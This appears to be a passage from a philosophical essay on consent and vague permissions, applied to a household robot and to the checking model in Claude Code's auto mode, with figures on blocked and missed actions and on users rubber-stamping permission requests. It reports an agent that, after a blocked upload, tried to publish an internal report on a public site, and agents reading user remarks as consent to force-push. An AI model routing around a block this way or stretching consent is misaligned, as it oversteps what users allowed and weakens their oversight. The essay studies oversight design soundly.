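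Anthropic's engineering report *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for how many harmless actions were blocked and how many overreaching ones got through. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and in auto mode a second model checks its riskier actions in place of the user. A quick first filter, instructed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. When a slower check reconsidered the actions the filter had stopped, that figure fell to 0.4 per cent, but the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The overreach figures are rough because they come from only 52 cases, but they suggest that the extra caution prevented some real overreach.

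### Asking for consent

A quota would let the robot do more, but the resulting permissions might contradict one another. Consent also lets the robot do more, without that risk. If Ana agrees to let the robot move her bicycle, moving it becomes permitted on every sharpening, and she doesn't have to decide whether the bicycle was inside her boundary.

Dougherty explains this by normative powers, which are people's powers to change their own and one another's duties, for example by promising. He holds that one of these, the power to give up a claim against somebody, works on indeterminate claims too. Suppose it is a borderline case whether a party that stays noisy until half past eleven goes on too late. If all the residents agree that parties may be noisy until midnight, this party becomes determinately permissible. Giving up a claim adds a freedom, while promises can also remove indeterminacy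 but only by adding duties.

The power covers only indeterminacy that comes from claims their holders can give up. Neighbours who agree not to object do not make it permissible to end the life of a borderline person. Carl cannot consent on Ana's behalf, even if he owns the robot. A comment in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* adds that consent does not always cancel a crossing.

Consent can be vague too, like the borderline promise in Williams's story. Suppose Ana tells the robot to "clear the hall before the guests come". She may mean only the shoes and boxes (the narrow reading) or her bicycle as well (the wide reading). If both readings are admissible, they combine with the three sharpenings of her boundary to give six cases. Moving the bicycle is forbidden in only one of them, where her boundary includes what she owns and her consent is narrow, but that is enough for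 the strict rule to block it.

Programmers often give instructions that leave it unclear what an agent may do. For example, a user may ask Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a program) without saying whether it may force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of the work. Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases it examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

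Philosophers still debate what determines the scope of consent (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*). According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, the person who consents must share with the recipient an understanding of how her consent will change the boundaries between them. If Ana was thinking of shoes and the robot of bicycles, they had no such understanding about the bicycle. The simplest solution is for the robot to ask, "Does that include your bicycle?"

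### Too many questions

A robot that asks about every borderline case will soon get careless answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. In each session, the researchers replaced one requested command with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

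The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the results in support of a product that replaces most such requests. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session. The decline also makes consent a weaker remedy. Someone who approves the fifty-first request without reading it arguably does not know what she is agreeing to, so her click would not be valid consent on the account that requires a shared understanding.

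The robot should therefore save its questions for cases that matter and combine several steps into one question. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them, but 3 per cent of single requests. Users probably rejected many of those plans for their quality, not their safety, but they at least seem to have read them. "May I move your bicycle and the boxes so that I can clean the whole hall?" will probably get a more thoughtful answer than five separate questions.

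### Other routes and standing agreements

The robot often doesn't need to ask, because it can reach the same goal another way. It can vacuum around the bicycle, or start in the kitchen and return once Ana has taken the bicycle out. Suppose every step in the model's ten-step jobs has a second route, which also has an independent one-in-ten chance of being borderline. The chance that both routes are borderline is then one in a hundred, and the share of jobs the robot can finish rises from 35 to about 90 per cent. Real alternatives are less independent, since two ways past a bicycle may both involve touching it.

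Claude Code's auto mode works on this principle. When the checking model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user. So after a wrongly blocked action, the agent can usually still finish the job with one more attempt. But the model has to check the new attempt too. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says auto mode stopped it.

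When the same doubt keeps coming up, a standing agreement avoids repeated questions and detours. The household could agree to let the robot move any unlocked bicycle up to two metres along the wall. Anthropic similarly lets users name trusted places and exceptions in advance. But people who are tired of questions may grant too much permission. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for commands, many of them broad enough to allow practically anything.

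An agreement need not be explicit. Dougherty argues that if parties keep ending at midnight, and the residents come to accept this and know that the others do too, they have given up their claims against noise before midnight. Grudgingly putting up with the noise is not enough. Their silence counts as acceptance only if they knew what was going on and could have objected without much trouble. So the robot may not take a month without complaints as Ana's agreement, since she may never have noticed that her bicycle moved.

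A majority of the household also cannot give up the claims of the rest, unless those who disagree accept that a vote should settle such matters. Dougherty adds that an unjust convention may fail to create permissions even when the people it disadvantages accept it. A lodger who has learned to expect no privacy does not give others permission to open her letters by shrugging when they do. Long acceptance can sometimes make the loss of a claim over property permanent, as when a landowner lets people use a path for years, but he thinks this is much harder, perhaps impossible, for claims over one's own body. Ana's housemates could reasonably treat a rule about bicycles as settled after a few years, but the robot would still have to ask before taking hold of her arm on the stairs.
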